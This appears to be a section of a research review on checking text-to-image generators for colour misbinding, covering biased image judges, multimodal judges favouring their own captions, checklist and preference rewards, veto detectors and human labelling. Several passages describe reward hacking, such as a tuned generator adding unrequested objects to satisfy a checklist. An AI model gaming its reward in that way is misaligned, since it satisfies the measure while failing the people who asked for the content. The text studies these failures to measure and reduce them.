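The vision-language judge passed 95.0% of correct images from both models, so its bias between them comes from the wrong images it passed. It passed 34.7% of the wrong picked images and 18.8% of the wrong trained-model images. In the second check the rates were further apart, at 40.9% and 6.7%. If it had passed 18.8% of both kinds of wrong image in the first check, it would have put best-of-16 about 4 points behind, close to the human result.

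Bhatnagar attributes this to selection. The picker had ranked each picked image above 15 others, so the wrong ones tend to have faults that a vision-language model misses. Bhatnagar also raised the required probability from 0.5 to 0.82, but this barely helped, and the judge still passed 40.0% of the wrong picked images in the second check.

Part of the gap is probably due to the two groups of wrong images containing different mistakes. In the first check, people rejected 118 picked images and 96 trained-model images. Prompts that specify a position produced 40 of the rejected picked images (34%) but only 11 of the rejected trained-model images (11%), and the vision-language judge is poor at checking positions. On those prompts, best-of-16 scored 37 points below the trained model when people judged the images, but only 6 points below when the vision-language judge did. That difference amounts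 to 24 prompts, which is the judge's entire net error in the first check. In the second check, the judge's net difference from people was 40 prompts, and position prompts account for 23 of them. The judge's overall error is therefore weak evidence that it overlooks misbound colours.

A judge from another family made the same kind of error. The picker and the original vision-language judge both contain Qwen3 language models, so Bhatnagar tried Idefics3-8B, which another group trained and built on Llama 3.1. It passed 32.2% of the wrong picked images, almost as many as the original judge. Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times as large as the original judge, passed 33.1%. With both judges, the trained model's lead was still smaller than with human labels. Idefics3 came closer to the human result in the first check, but partly because it also rejected more of the correct picked images, which offset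 some of the wrong ones it passed.

A more capable commercial model won't necessarily solve the problem either. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* tested GPT-5.5 on pictures of clovers whose leaflets people could clearly count. The model gave the right count for only about 60%.

A judge can be held out from training and selection without being independent of them. The detector judge used a different detector from the reward, and Idefics3 came from a different family than the picker, but neither difference removed the bias. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the picker, or having people check the selected images.

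### Do judges favour related models?

A judge might also favour the output of models related to it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) measured this for image captions. Twelve multimodal language models each captioned 4,500 photographs, and every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without.

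A model might give its own caption a high score because it favours its own work or because the caption is good. To separate the two, Koyama and colleagues averaged each judge's scores for each captioning model. They rescaled the averages so that every judge had the same mean and spread, then did the same for every captioning model. A positive result means that a judge rated a model's captions higher than the other judges did, after allowing for that judge's general strictness.

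All twelve models favoured their own captions, with and without the reference captions. InternVL2.5-8B had the strongest preference, at about 3.0, while GPT-4o scored 0.55 with references and 1.08 without. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 ratings of one another's captions were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which had inherited some of its components or training data. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found that multimodal judges tended to give their own answers higher scores.

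The last rescaling gives every captioning model the same spread, so a large value can correspond to a small difference in the original scores. The judges or related models also wrote the captions in these results, whereas in Bhatnagar's experiment an image generator made all the pictures and the picker only chose among them. A bias towards related models' prose therefore cannot explain a judge's false passes in that experiment, although related models may miss the same faults in a picture.

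Koyama and colleagues reduced self-preference by combining judges in an ensemble, using human ratings of captions to choose and weight them. With five judges, the ensemble's average self-preference was 0.15. It agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one set of captions (56.4 against 56.1) and slightly less on another (59.0 against 61.5).

In text, a taste that all models share may matter more than loyalty to one's own model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the descriptions. Żatuchin's model of the choices is

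$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where *y* is how often model *j* chose the text by model *i* over the human one. The terms *a* and *b* measure how appealing each writer is and how much each chooser likes model-written text in general, *e* is the remaining error, and γ is the extra preference for a model's own text. Across 21,828 choices, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would probably have revealed a preference of more than about 3.4 points.

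All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Replacing one of these models with another as the judge would leave most of that bias in place. Bhatnagar's result with Idefics3 was similar for images, as changing the model family did not remove most of the false passes.

### More attempts mean more chances of a false pass

Selection can also raise the error rate without favouring deceptive images. In *Calibrate What You SHIP*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that generate images one after another and release the first that passes a threshold. Developers often set the threshold using single images, but in these systems a hard prompt gets many attempts, and each one is another chance of a false pass.

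Suppose half of all prompts are easy. For these, 90% of images pass, and 5% of the passing images are wrong. For the hard prompts, only 5% of images pass, and all of those are wrong. Among single images that pass, the share of wrong ones is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 1}{0.9 + 0.05} = 10\%$$

With up to 16 attempts, nearly every easy prompt gets an image, and so do 56% of the hard ones (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The share of released images that are wrong rises to 39% ((0.05 + 0.56)/1.56), although the judge and the threshold are the same.

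Yin and colleagues measured this effect with FLUX.1-dev on GenEval 2. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to select which images to release and Qwen3-VL-8B as the held-out judge. They defined risk as one minus the held-out judge's Soft-TIFA geometric mean, and aimed for an average of at most 0.30. Single images that passed the usual threshold had a risk of 0.211, but images released after up to 16 attempts had a risk of 0.310. The extra attempts for hard prompts added 0.108 to the risk, while releasing the first image to pass, instead of an average passing image, lowered it by only 0.009.

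Choosing the image the picker preferred out of 16, instead of the first to pass, lowered the measured risk to 0.225. But the picker and the held-out judge are both Qwen models and answered the same questions, so the measured risk is too low if both miss the same faults. InternVL3, a judge from another model family, ranked the release methods in the same order but gave different levels of risk.

The proposed remedy, SHIP, sets the threshold by running the whole search on separate prompts and scoring only the images that it releases. This lowered the risk from 0.310 to 0.162, but the share of prompts that received an image fell from 57% to 44%. Much of the improvement came from calibrating on one image per prompt instead of treating 16 images of the same prompt as independent, which by itself lowered the risk to 0.196.

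Two people then checked the released images and found that the share with at least one wrong or doubtful part fell from 38% to 28%. SHIP can guarantee a limit on the held-out judge's measure of risk, but not on the errors that people see. Its remaining failures were mostly in counts, positions and actions. Yin and colleagues give no separate figure for misbinding.

### When both judges must pass an image

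Requiring both of Bhatnagar's judges to pass an image kept false passes low, at 11.0% of wrong picked images and 7.3% of wrong trained-model images. But this rule passed 77.9% of correct picked images and 87.4% of correct trained-model images, so it exaggerated the trained model's lead almost as much as the detector judge did alone.

The percentages also show that the judges' errors overlap. Of the 118 picked images that were wrong, the detector judge accepted 16, the vision-language judge accepted 41, and both accepted 13. If the errors had been independent, both would have accepted only five or six. The correlation between the judges' verdicts on these images is about 0.39, close to the 0.41 in the earlier worked example of unanimous judges. This correlation is measured directly on generated images, but the sample is small and covers all kinds of error. Most images have a single label,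 so a few of the 13 may be labelling mistakes.

Adding the vision-language judge to the detector judge achieved very little. Across both sets of images, it removed 5 more wrong images but also 10 more correct ones. Although the two judges work in quite different ways, the vision-language judge accepted most of the wrong images that the detector judge had missed.

The rule is still useful as a filter. Of the images it accepted, about 94% of the picked images and 97% of the trained-model images were correct. It suits tasks where rejecting good images does little harm, such as collecting reliable examples. It is less suitable for comparing two models when it rejects more of one model's correct images than of the other's.

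### The run without a KL penalty

Bhatnagar also tested two other public Flow-GRPO versions of the same base model, counting an image as correct only if both judges passed it. One version came from a second training run by other researchers, and the other from Liu and colleagues' run without a KL penalty. The table gives the share of prompts for which one image was correct, and compares best-of-16 with each trained model.

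| Trained model | One image correct | Best-of-16 minus trained model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, with KL penalty | 68.5% | −9.7 |
| Second run | 69.6% | −10.9 |
| Without KL penalty | 58.1% | +0.7 |

Liu and colleagues had reported the same GenEval score, 0.95, with and without the penalty. On the new prompts, the unpenalised model scored about 10 points lower than the main model. The gap was smaller on prompts about object position (73.7% compared with 78.2%) than on the others (54.2% compared with 66.1%).

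This suggests the penalty protects abilities that GenEval's prompts do not test. But the evidence is a single run, which may also have differed in other ways, such as training length. People did not label its images, and Bhatnagar gives no separate result for its colour binding.

The judges also disagreed on another generator. Best-of-16 sampling from FLUX.1-dev scored 9.2 points below a version of the model trained on GenEval according to the detector judge, but 0.3 points above it according to the vision-language judge. Those images have no human labels either.

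### Three colours, and colour with position

Two groups of 60 prompts come closest to testing binding. One group asks for three colour bindings, such as "a red microwave, a brown broccoli, and an orange tennis racket". The other combines colour with position, as in "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". Another 21 prompts ask for two coloured objects of kinds that GenEval's detector cannot recognise. The table shows best-of-16 minus the trained model, in points. The two judges' figures are averages over many images per prompt, while people judged one image from each model.

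| Prompts | Both judges must pass | People, first check | People, second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colour bindings | −21.3 | −6.7 | −8.3 |
| Two colour bindings, new objects | −21.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour and position | −38.9 | −36.7 | −38.3 |

On three-colour prompts, people accepted 71.7% of the picked images and 78.3% of the trained-model images in the first check. The interval for the difference (picked minus trained) runs from −20.0 to +6.7 percentage points, so the trained model may have no advantage. The two judges together accepted only 28% of the same picked images. Most of the trained model's apparent advantage on these prompts arises because the judges rejected correct images.

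For colour with position, human labels confirm the trained model's advantage. People accepted 85.0% of its images and 48.3% of the picked images. A better picker would not close this gap, because only 58.3% of these prompts have an image among 32 base images that both judges pass, while a single trained-model image passes 73.4% of the time. For three colours, 66.1% of prompts have such an image among 16 base images, while a single trained-model image passes 46.0% of the time. The picker is the limit there, since the images it picks pass only 24.7% of the time.

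In a third check, people looked through up to eight images from the base model for a correct one, and the result was similar. On prompts without a position, they found one among the first three images 76.2% of the time, about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct (75.9%). On position prompts, they found one among eight images only 51.9% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92.4% of the time. This method slightly favours the base model, because a labeller who sometimes accepts a wrong image has several chances to do so.

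Training mostly made rare successes common. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and missed 3 that the base model solved. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Most of the 10 it still missed combined a position with unusual colours, including the green laptop and the pink pizza.

Like GenEval's scores, these figures are not misbinding rates. The labellers marked each object and colour separately, but Bhatnagar reports results only for whole images. Counting the images in which every object is present but the colours are swapped would measure misbinding directly.

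## Human votes, human audits and updated judges in training

In Bhatnagar's experiment, people judged finished images. People can also take part in training by voting on pairs of images, looking through a tuned generator's failures, or labelling its images as it learns. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, combined votes with an audit of failures. They work for Arena, a company that ranks generators by having users of its website choose which of two images they prefer for a prompt. They tuned two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4.

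### Why votes say little about binding

Ban and colleagues made their preference reward by training Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, on about 5 million Arena votes. The votes covered images from more than 100 generators. The reward takes a prompt and one image and returns a score *s*. Training fits these scores to the votes using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a user prefers image A to image B is

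$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose two images are equally attractive, but one has its colours swapped, and users always choose the correct one. A reward that ignores binding scores both images the same and gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, so its loss on that vote is log 2, or 0.69. If such pairs make up 1% of the votes, learning to recognise correct binding can lower the average loss by at most 0.007. Lo's argument about CLIP's training captions has the same form. Some votes may also train the reward to favour incorrect binding, because a user can prefer a striking picture with swapped colours to a dull correct one.

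Training FLUX.2-dev on votes alone made it less faithful to prompts. With both the new reward and PickScore, a vision-language judge rated the base model's images as more faithful, increasingly so as training went on. With the new reward, the images stayed at least as attractive as the base model's, so training favoured looks over requested content.

Arena's public ranking also differs from a ranking by faithfulness to the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, tested 11 commercial generators on 310 long prompts written by Arena users. Recraft V4 came fourth of the 11 for faithfulness but was only 29th in the public ranking, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 came tenth for faithfulness and was 15th in the public ranking.

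### A checklist for a red cat on a blue chair

Both studies therefore added a checklist reward, in which some questions depend on others. If the image has no chair, for example, "Is the chair blue?" automatically counts as "no". The reward is the share of questions answered "yes".

The table applies the checklist that *Arena-T2I Hard* gives for "a red cat sitting on a blue chair" to two wrong images.

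| Question | Blue cat on a red chair | Red cat, no chair |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat in the image? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cat red? | No | Yes |
| Is there a chair in the image? | Yes | No |
| Is the chair blue? | No | No (automatic) |
| Is the cat sitting on the chair? | Yes | No (automatic) |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The checklist penalises each wrong colour, but the misbound image still scores higher than the one with a missing chair. The penalty shrinks on longer prompts. The prompts used to train FLUX.2-dev had 18 questions on average, so swapping two colours would typically lower the score by 2/18, or 0.11.

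The judge can also answer a colour question wrongly. To measure such errors, the researchers had a person answer 1,810 checklist questions about 100 images. The answers from Qwen3.5-27B, the judge used for training in the earlier study, matched the person's on 91.9% of the questions, but most of the right answers were "yes". When the right answer was "no", the two best judges still answered "yes" 15% to 19% of the time, and a third judge did so about half the time. These rates cover all kinds of question, so the rate for colours alone may differ.

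The earlier study trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards and scored the results on the 310 hard prompts. The base model satisfied 32.8% of the checklist questions. Training on PickScore alone raised this to 35.3%, while HPSv3 alone lowered it to 28.1%. A weighted sum of four preference rewards gave 32.2%, slightly below the base model. PickScore and the checklist together gave 40.5%. This last run had an advantage because its reward used the same kind of checklist as the test, although a different model answered the test questions.

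People also compared the tuned models' images in 1,899 blind votes. They preferred the model trained on PickScore and the checklist to the base model 55.9% of the time, and to the model trained on four preference rewards 70.2% of the time. The voters chose the better image overall, so these figures do not measure binding.

The researchers normalised each reward separately, as Lyu and colleagues did. This won 51.3% of overall comparisons against a plain sum, but the plain sum won 57.2% on faithfulness alone. The faithfulness figure is rough because a keyword search extracted the verdicts from the judge's written reasoning and found none in 30% to 40% of cases. Still, it suggests that separate normalisation may mainly protect the images' appearance.

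### Win rates for each combination of rewards

For the main experiment, Ban and colleagues generated images for 1,000 Arena prompts with FLUX.2-dev and with each tuned version. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared every pair twice, once in each order. It followed a rubric from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) that covers faithfulness, rendered text and overall quality. GPT-5.4 then judged the same pairs. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the base model, so 50% means the two were level. The checklist-only run used no preference reward, so its figures appear twice.

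| Training reward | Gemini, Arena votes | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena votes | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| The same, with a constraint on unrequested content | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
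| Average of the last two models | **66.0%** | **62.6%** | **57.2%** | **62.3%** |

Neither kind of reward was enough by itself. Training on the checklist alone made the images much worse overall, washing out detail and sometimes losing a requested style. Training on the checklist and a preference reward together produced better images than the base model, according to both judges.

Adding more of the older rewards did not work. Ban and colleagues also ran the standard recipe for DiffusionNFT, the training algorithm they used throughout. The recipe combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds GenEval in one stage and a text-rendering reward in another. The trained model beat the base model only 29.0% of the time with Gemini as the judge and 39.6% with GPT-5.4.

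The size of some improvements depends on the judge. With the Arena reward, which was trained on 5 million Arena votes, the constraint added 5.3 points when Gemini was the judge but only 0.4 when GPT-5.4 was. In the runs with the constraint, the Arena reward did better than PickScore under Gemini but worse under GPT-5.4.

Gemini's figures are probably a little too high because Ban and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each run and used the same 1,000 prompts to choose the one Gemini rated highest and to report its score. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. They then tested the chosen checkpoints on 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, where preference and checklist together scored 55.6%, the version with the constraint 56.3%, and the averaged model 60.1%. Combining votes with a checklist still helped, but the constraint added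 less than a percentage point.

None of these comparisons has a separate score for binding, so a higher win rate could come from better binding, fewer missing objects, cleaner text or a more attractive picture.

### Extra objects that satisfy the checklist

The checklist questions cover only whether requested things are present, so a generator can raise its score by adding objects that make the answers obvious. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained on preference and checklist rewards also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table.

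The same exploit could hide misbinding. Suppose the prompt asks for a red cat on a blue chair, but the image shows a blue cat on a red chair, with a red cat and a blue chair in the background. A lenient judge could still answer "yes" to both colour questions. GenEval's binding task has a similar gap.

The constraint reward uses questions about things that should be absent. One standard question is whether the image is free of prominent objects or scenery that the prompt did not request. A judge that answers this correctly would catch the second cat and chair.

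When applied to every prompt, the constraint also removed harmless detail. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, may be happy to see flowers beside it. A language model therefore sorted the prompts by how much freedom they leave, and only those it labelled "strict", about 31% of the training prompts, received the constraint reward. With the Arena reward, this gate raised Gemini's win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not and agreed with the model on 89.5% of them. On the other 69% of training prompts, nothing penalises a generator for hiding a misbound object behind a correct copy.

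### From 205 failures to two vetoes

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 failures of the best model trained with the constraint and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. Like the 200 labelled images behind ArtifactReward, the audit shows that inspecting a modest number of images can uncover faults that a reward encourages.

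Misbinding was not one of the recurring faults. It may have been rare, or the audit may have missed it. Ban and colleagues do not explain how they selected the 205 failures, though the number is close to the 204 prompts on which Gemini clearly preferred the base model. If the failures came from that list, images whose misbinding Gemini did not detect would have been less likely to reach the auditors.

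The researchers built a detector for each fault by turning it into a question for Qwen3.6-27B. Garbled text is visible in a single image, so they asked Qwen whether the image was free of it. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge from one image, so they showed Qwen the tuned generator's image next to the frozen base model's image for the same prompt and asked which looked more photorealistic. They used the photorealism detector only when the prompt asked for a non-photographic style.

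The second detector works like a proximity penalty on one property and leaves the generator free to change in other ways. The study's ordinary KL penalty had a tiny weight, 0.0001 for FLUX.2-dev. A similar comparison for binding could detect when a tuned model binds worse than its base model, but it would miss colours that both models put on the wrong objects.

When a detector finds a fault, it vetoes any positive preference reward. If *z* is the normalised preference reward and *v* is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

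$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

A veto for misbinding, which Ban and colleagues did not build, would cut a misbound image's preference reward to zero. Suppose an attractive misbound image has a preference reward of +1.5 and a checklist reward of −0.5, for a total of 1.0, while a plain correct image has −0.8 and +0.5, for a total of −0.3. Without a veto, training favours the misbound image. With one, that image's total falls to −0.5 and training favours the correct image. The correct image also keeps its checklist reward, which a rule that takes the minimum of the two rewards would discard. The veto works only if the detector finds the swap.

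The alternative was to add the detectors' verdicts to the total as another reward. With the Arena reward, this version beat the base model 52.6% of the time according to Gemini, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore, the figures were 41.9% and 57.1%. Ban and colleagues argue that an added reward gives the generator a new target to exploit, while a veto gives no reward for avoiding a fault. Normalisation may also have contributed, since it gives the detectors' verdicts as much spread as the preference reward, even when faults are rare.

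The veto worked better than an added reward, but it did not beat leaving the detectors out, which gave 64.2%. The models trained with and without vetoes failed on somewhat different prompts. Of the 1,000 prompts, the model without vetoes clearly lost to the base model on 204 and the model with vetoes on 234. They shared 92 of these losses, about twice the 48 expected if they failed independently. Averaging the two models' weight changes from training gave the best result, 66.0%.

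Parts of the reward may also share errors. Ban and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the starting point for the preference reward and as the judge for the checklist, the constraint and the detectors. If that model tends to misread a certain combination of colours, all four parts could accept the same misbound image.

### More votes and a live test

To measure the effect of the number of votes, Ban and colleagues retrained the generator using earlier checkpoints of their reward model. According to Gemini, the tuned generator beat its base model 53.7% of the time with about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with 5.6 million. These gains are fairly small for such large increases in data. GPT-5.4's preference for PickScore, which used about half a million votes, is another reason to be cautious about the value of more votes.

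More votes would contain more examples of misbinding. If misbinding decided 1% of votes, 10,000 votes would include 100 such examples and 5.6 million would include 56,000. But the share would be 1% in both cases, so misbinding would still have little influence on the reward model's average loss.

The strongest evidence that people liked the results comes from Arena's live website, where users compared the tuned models with other generators without knowing which was which. The averaged version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202, which is 69 points above the base model and corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The stated margins of error were 13 and 14 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

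The improvement for Ideogram-4 was smaller, from 1,204 to 1,224, with a margin of 13 points on the tuned model's score. Training this generator on the Arena reward without the checklist had been especially harmful, giving a win rate of only 26.6% with Gemini as the judge. Adding the checklist raised this to 40.1%, and then adding the constraint raised it to 55.3%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, these two versions scored 57.9% and 62.3%, so the judges disagreed about whether the version with only the checklist added was better than the base model.

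Live votes avoid the errors of automatic judges, but like the votes behind the reward, they can favour a misbound image when users overlook swapped colours or do not mind them. A 69-point lead is therefore good evidence that people prefer the tuned model's images, but only weak evidence about binding.

### Retraining the judge against reference images

Ban and colleagues kept their rewards fixed during each run. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, instead update the reward while the generator trains. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with reference images that are meant to be better than the generator's own. If the generator's images begin to score higher on average than the references, Adv-GRPO treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the reward to minimise

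$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log R(x_{\text{reference}})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - R(x_{\text{generated}})\bigr)\bigr]$$

This raises the scores of references and lowers those of generated images, so whatever the generator had been exploiting stops earning a reward.

Human feedback enters here only indirectly, through PickScore, the first reward tried, which was trained on people's votes. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image. In Kamath and colleagues' study, people rejected some of Qwen-Image's pictures, so a few references probably contain errors that the update trains the reward to score higher.

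Retraining also gives the reward little training signal about binding, because it never compares a picture with a copy that has attributes swapped between objects. If the references have finer textures or better lighting than the generator's images, the reward can separate the two groups by those differences alone, regardless of which colour is on which object.

Mao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 and had 12 expert raters compare images for aesthetics, quality and alignment with the prompt. With PickScore as the reward, Adv-GRPO and ordinary Flow-GRPO scored almost the same, 22.78 and 22.82, but raters preferred the quality of Adv-GRPO's images 70.0% of the time. Adv-GRPO's retraining had therefore removed some reward hacking that was not visible in the score. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty scored 21.84, barely above the base model's 21.70.

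The highest figure for prompt fidelity is for prompts that ask for written text, where raters judged Adv-GRPO better aligned than the base model 77.6% of the time. Alignment on these prompts depends largely on whether the words are right. The reward checks spelling by a fixed rule, so there was no judge to retrain. Mao and colleagues instead supplemented this reward with the image's CLIP similarity to a reference picture.

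Another version replaced PickScore with the vision model DINOv2 and a small classifier trained to tell reference images from generated ones. Its total GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and raters also preferred its prompt alignment over the base model's. This reward does not take the prompt as input, so it gives a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere the same score whichever colours the prompt specified. The improvement therefore probably came from clearer and more complete objects. Mao and colleagues do not report a separate score for GenEval's binding task.

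### Labelling images during training

In an older method, people judge the generator's own images in every round. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method in *HERO* on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training a separate model for each prompt. The generator draws 64 images, and a person marks each one good or bad and picks the best. A small network then learns to place good images close to the best one and bad images further away, and each image's reward is its closeness to the best one. The next round starts from noise similar to the noise that produced the good images.

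Eight rounds require 512 labels, which take a person roughly five minutes at about half a second per label, plus a few seconds to choose each best image. The table shows how often the raters judged that images met the conditions for each prompt. The PickScore runs used 50 rounds of reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | Base model | Trained on PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 71% | 81% |
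| A black cat sitting inside a cardboard box | 42% | 56% | 75% |
| Narcissus by a spring, with its reflection | 41% | 62% | 91% |
| Mountains viewed from a train window | 41% | 38% | 99.5% |

The mountain prompt shows how general preferences can conflict with a request. Training on PickScore made the model slightly worse, and Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way. The person labelling for HERO knew that the prompt required a window.

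The blue rose is the closest of these tests to binding, because an image counted as correct only if it showed a single blue rose inside a vase. But the prompt gives the vase no colour, so the test can't show whether the model swaps colours between objects. The base model also often left out the vase, so part of the gain came from adding it. HERO's figures include the benefit of starting from noise that had already produced good images, and they varied between raters, with a standard deviation of about 12 points for the rose and 13 for the cat.

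For a prompt with two coloured objects, a person could mark every image with the colours swapped as bad. This would give HERO a direct signal about binding, but HERO also needs good images to learn from, so the base model must sometimes get the colours right. Extending this to other prompts is harder. Hiranaka and colleagues found that a preference for snowy or green scenery carried over from images of the train window to images of a hiker, but they did not test whether learning to colour one object correctly helps with another.
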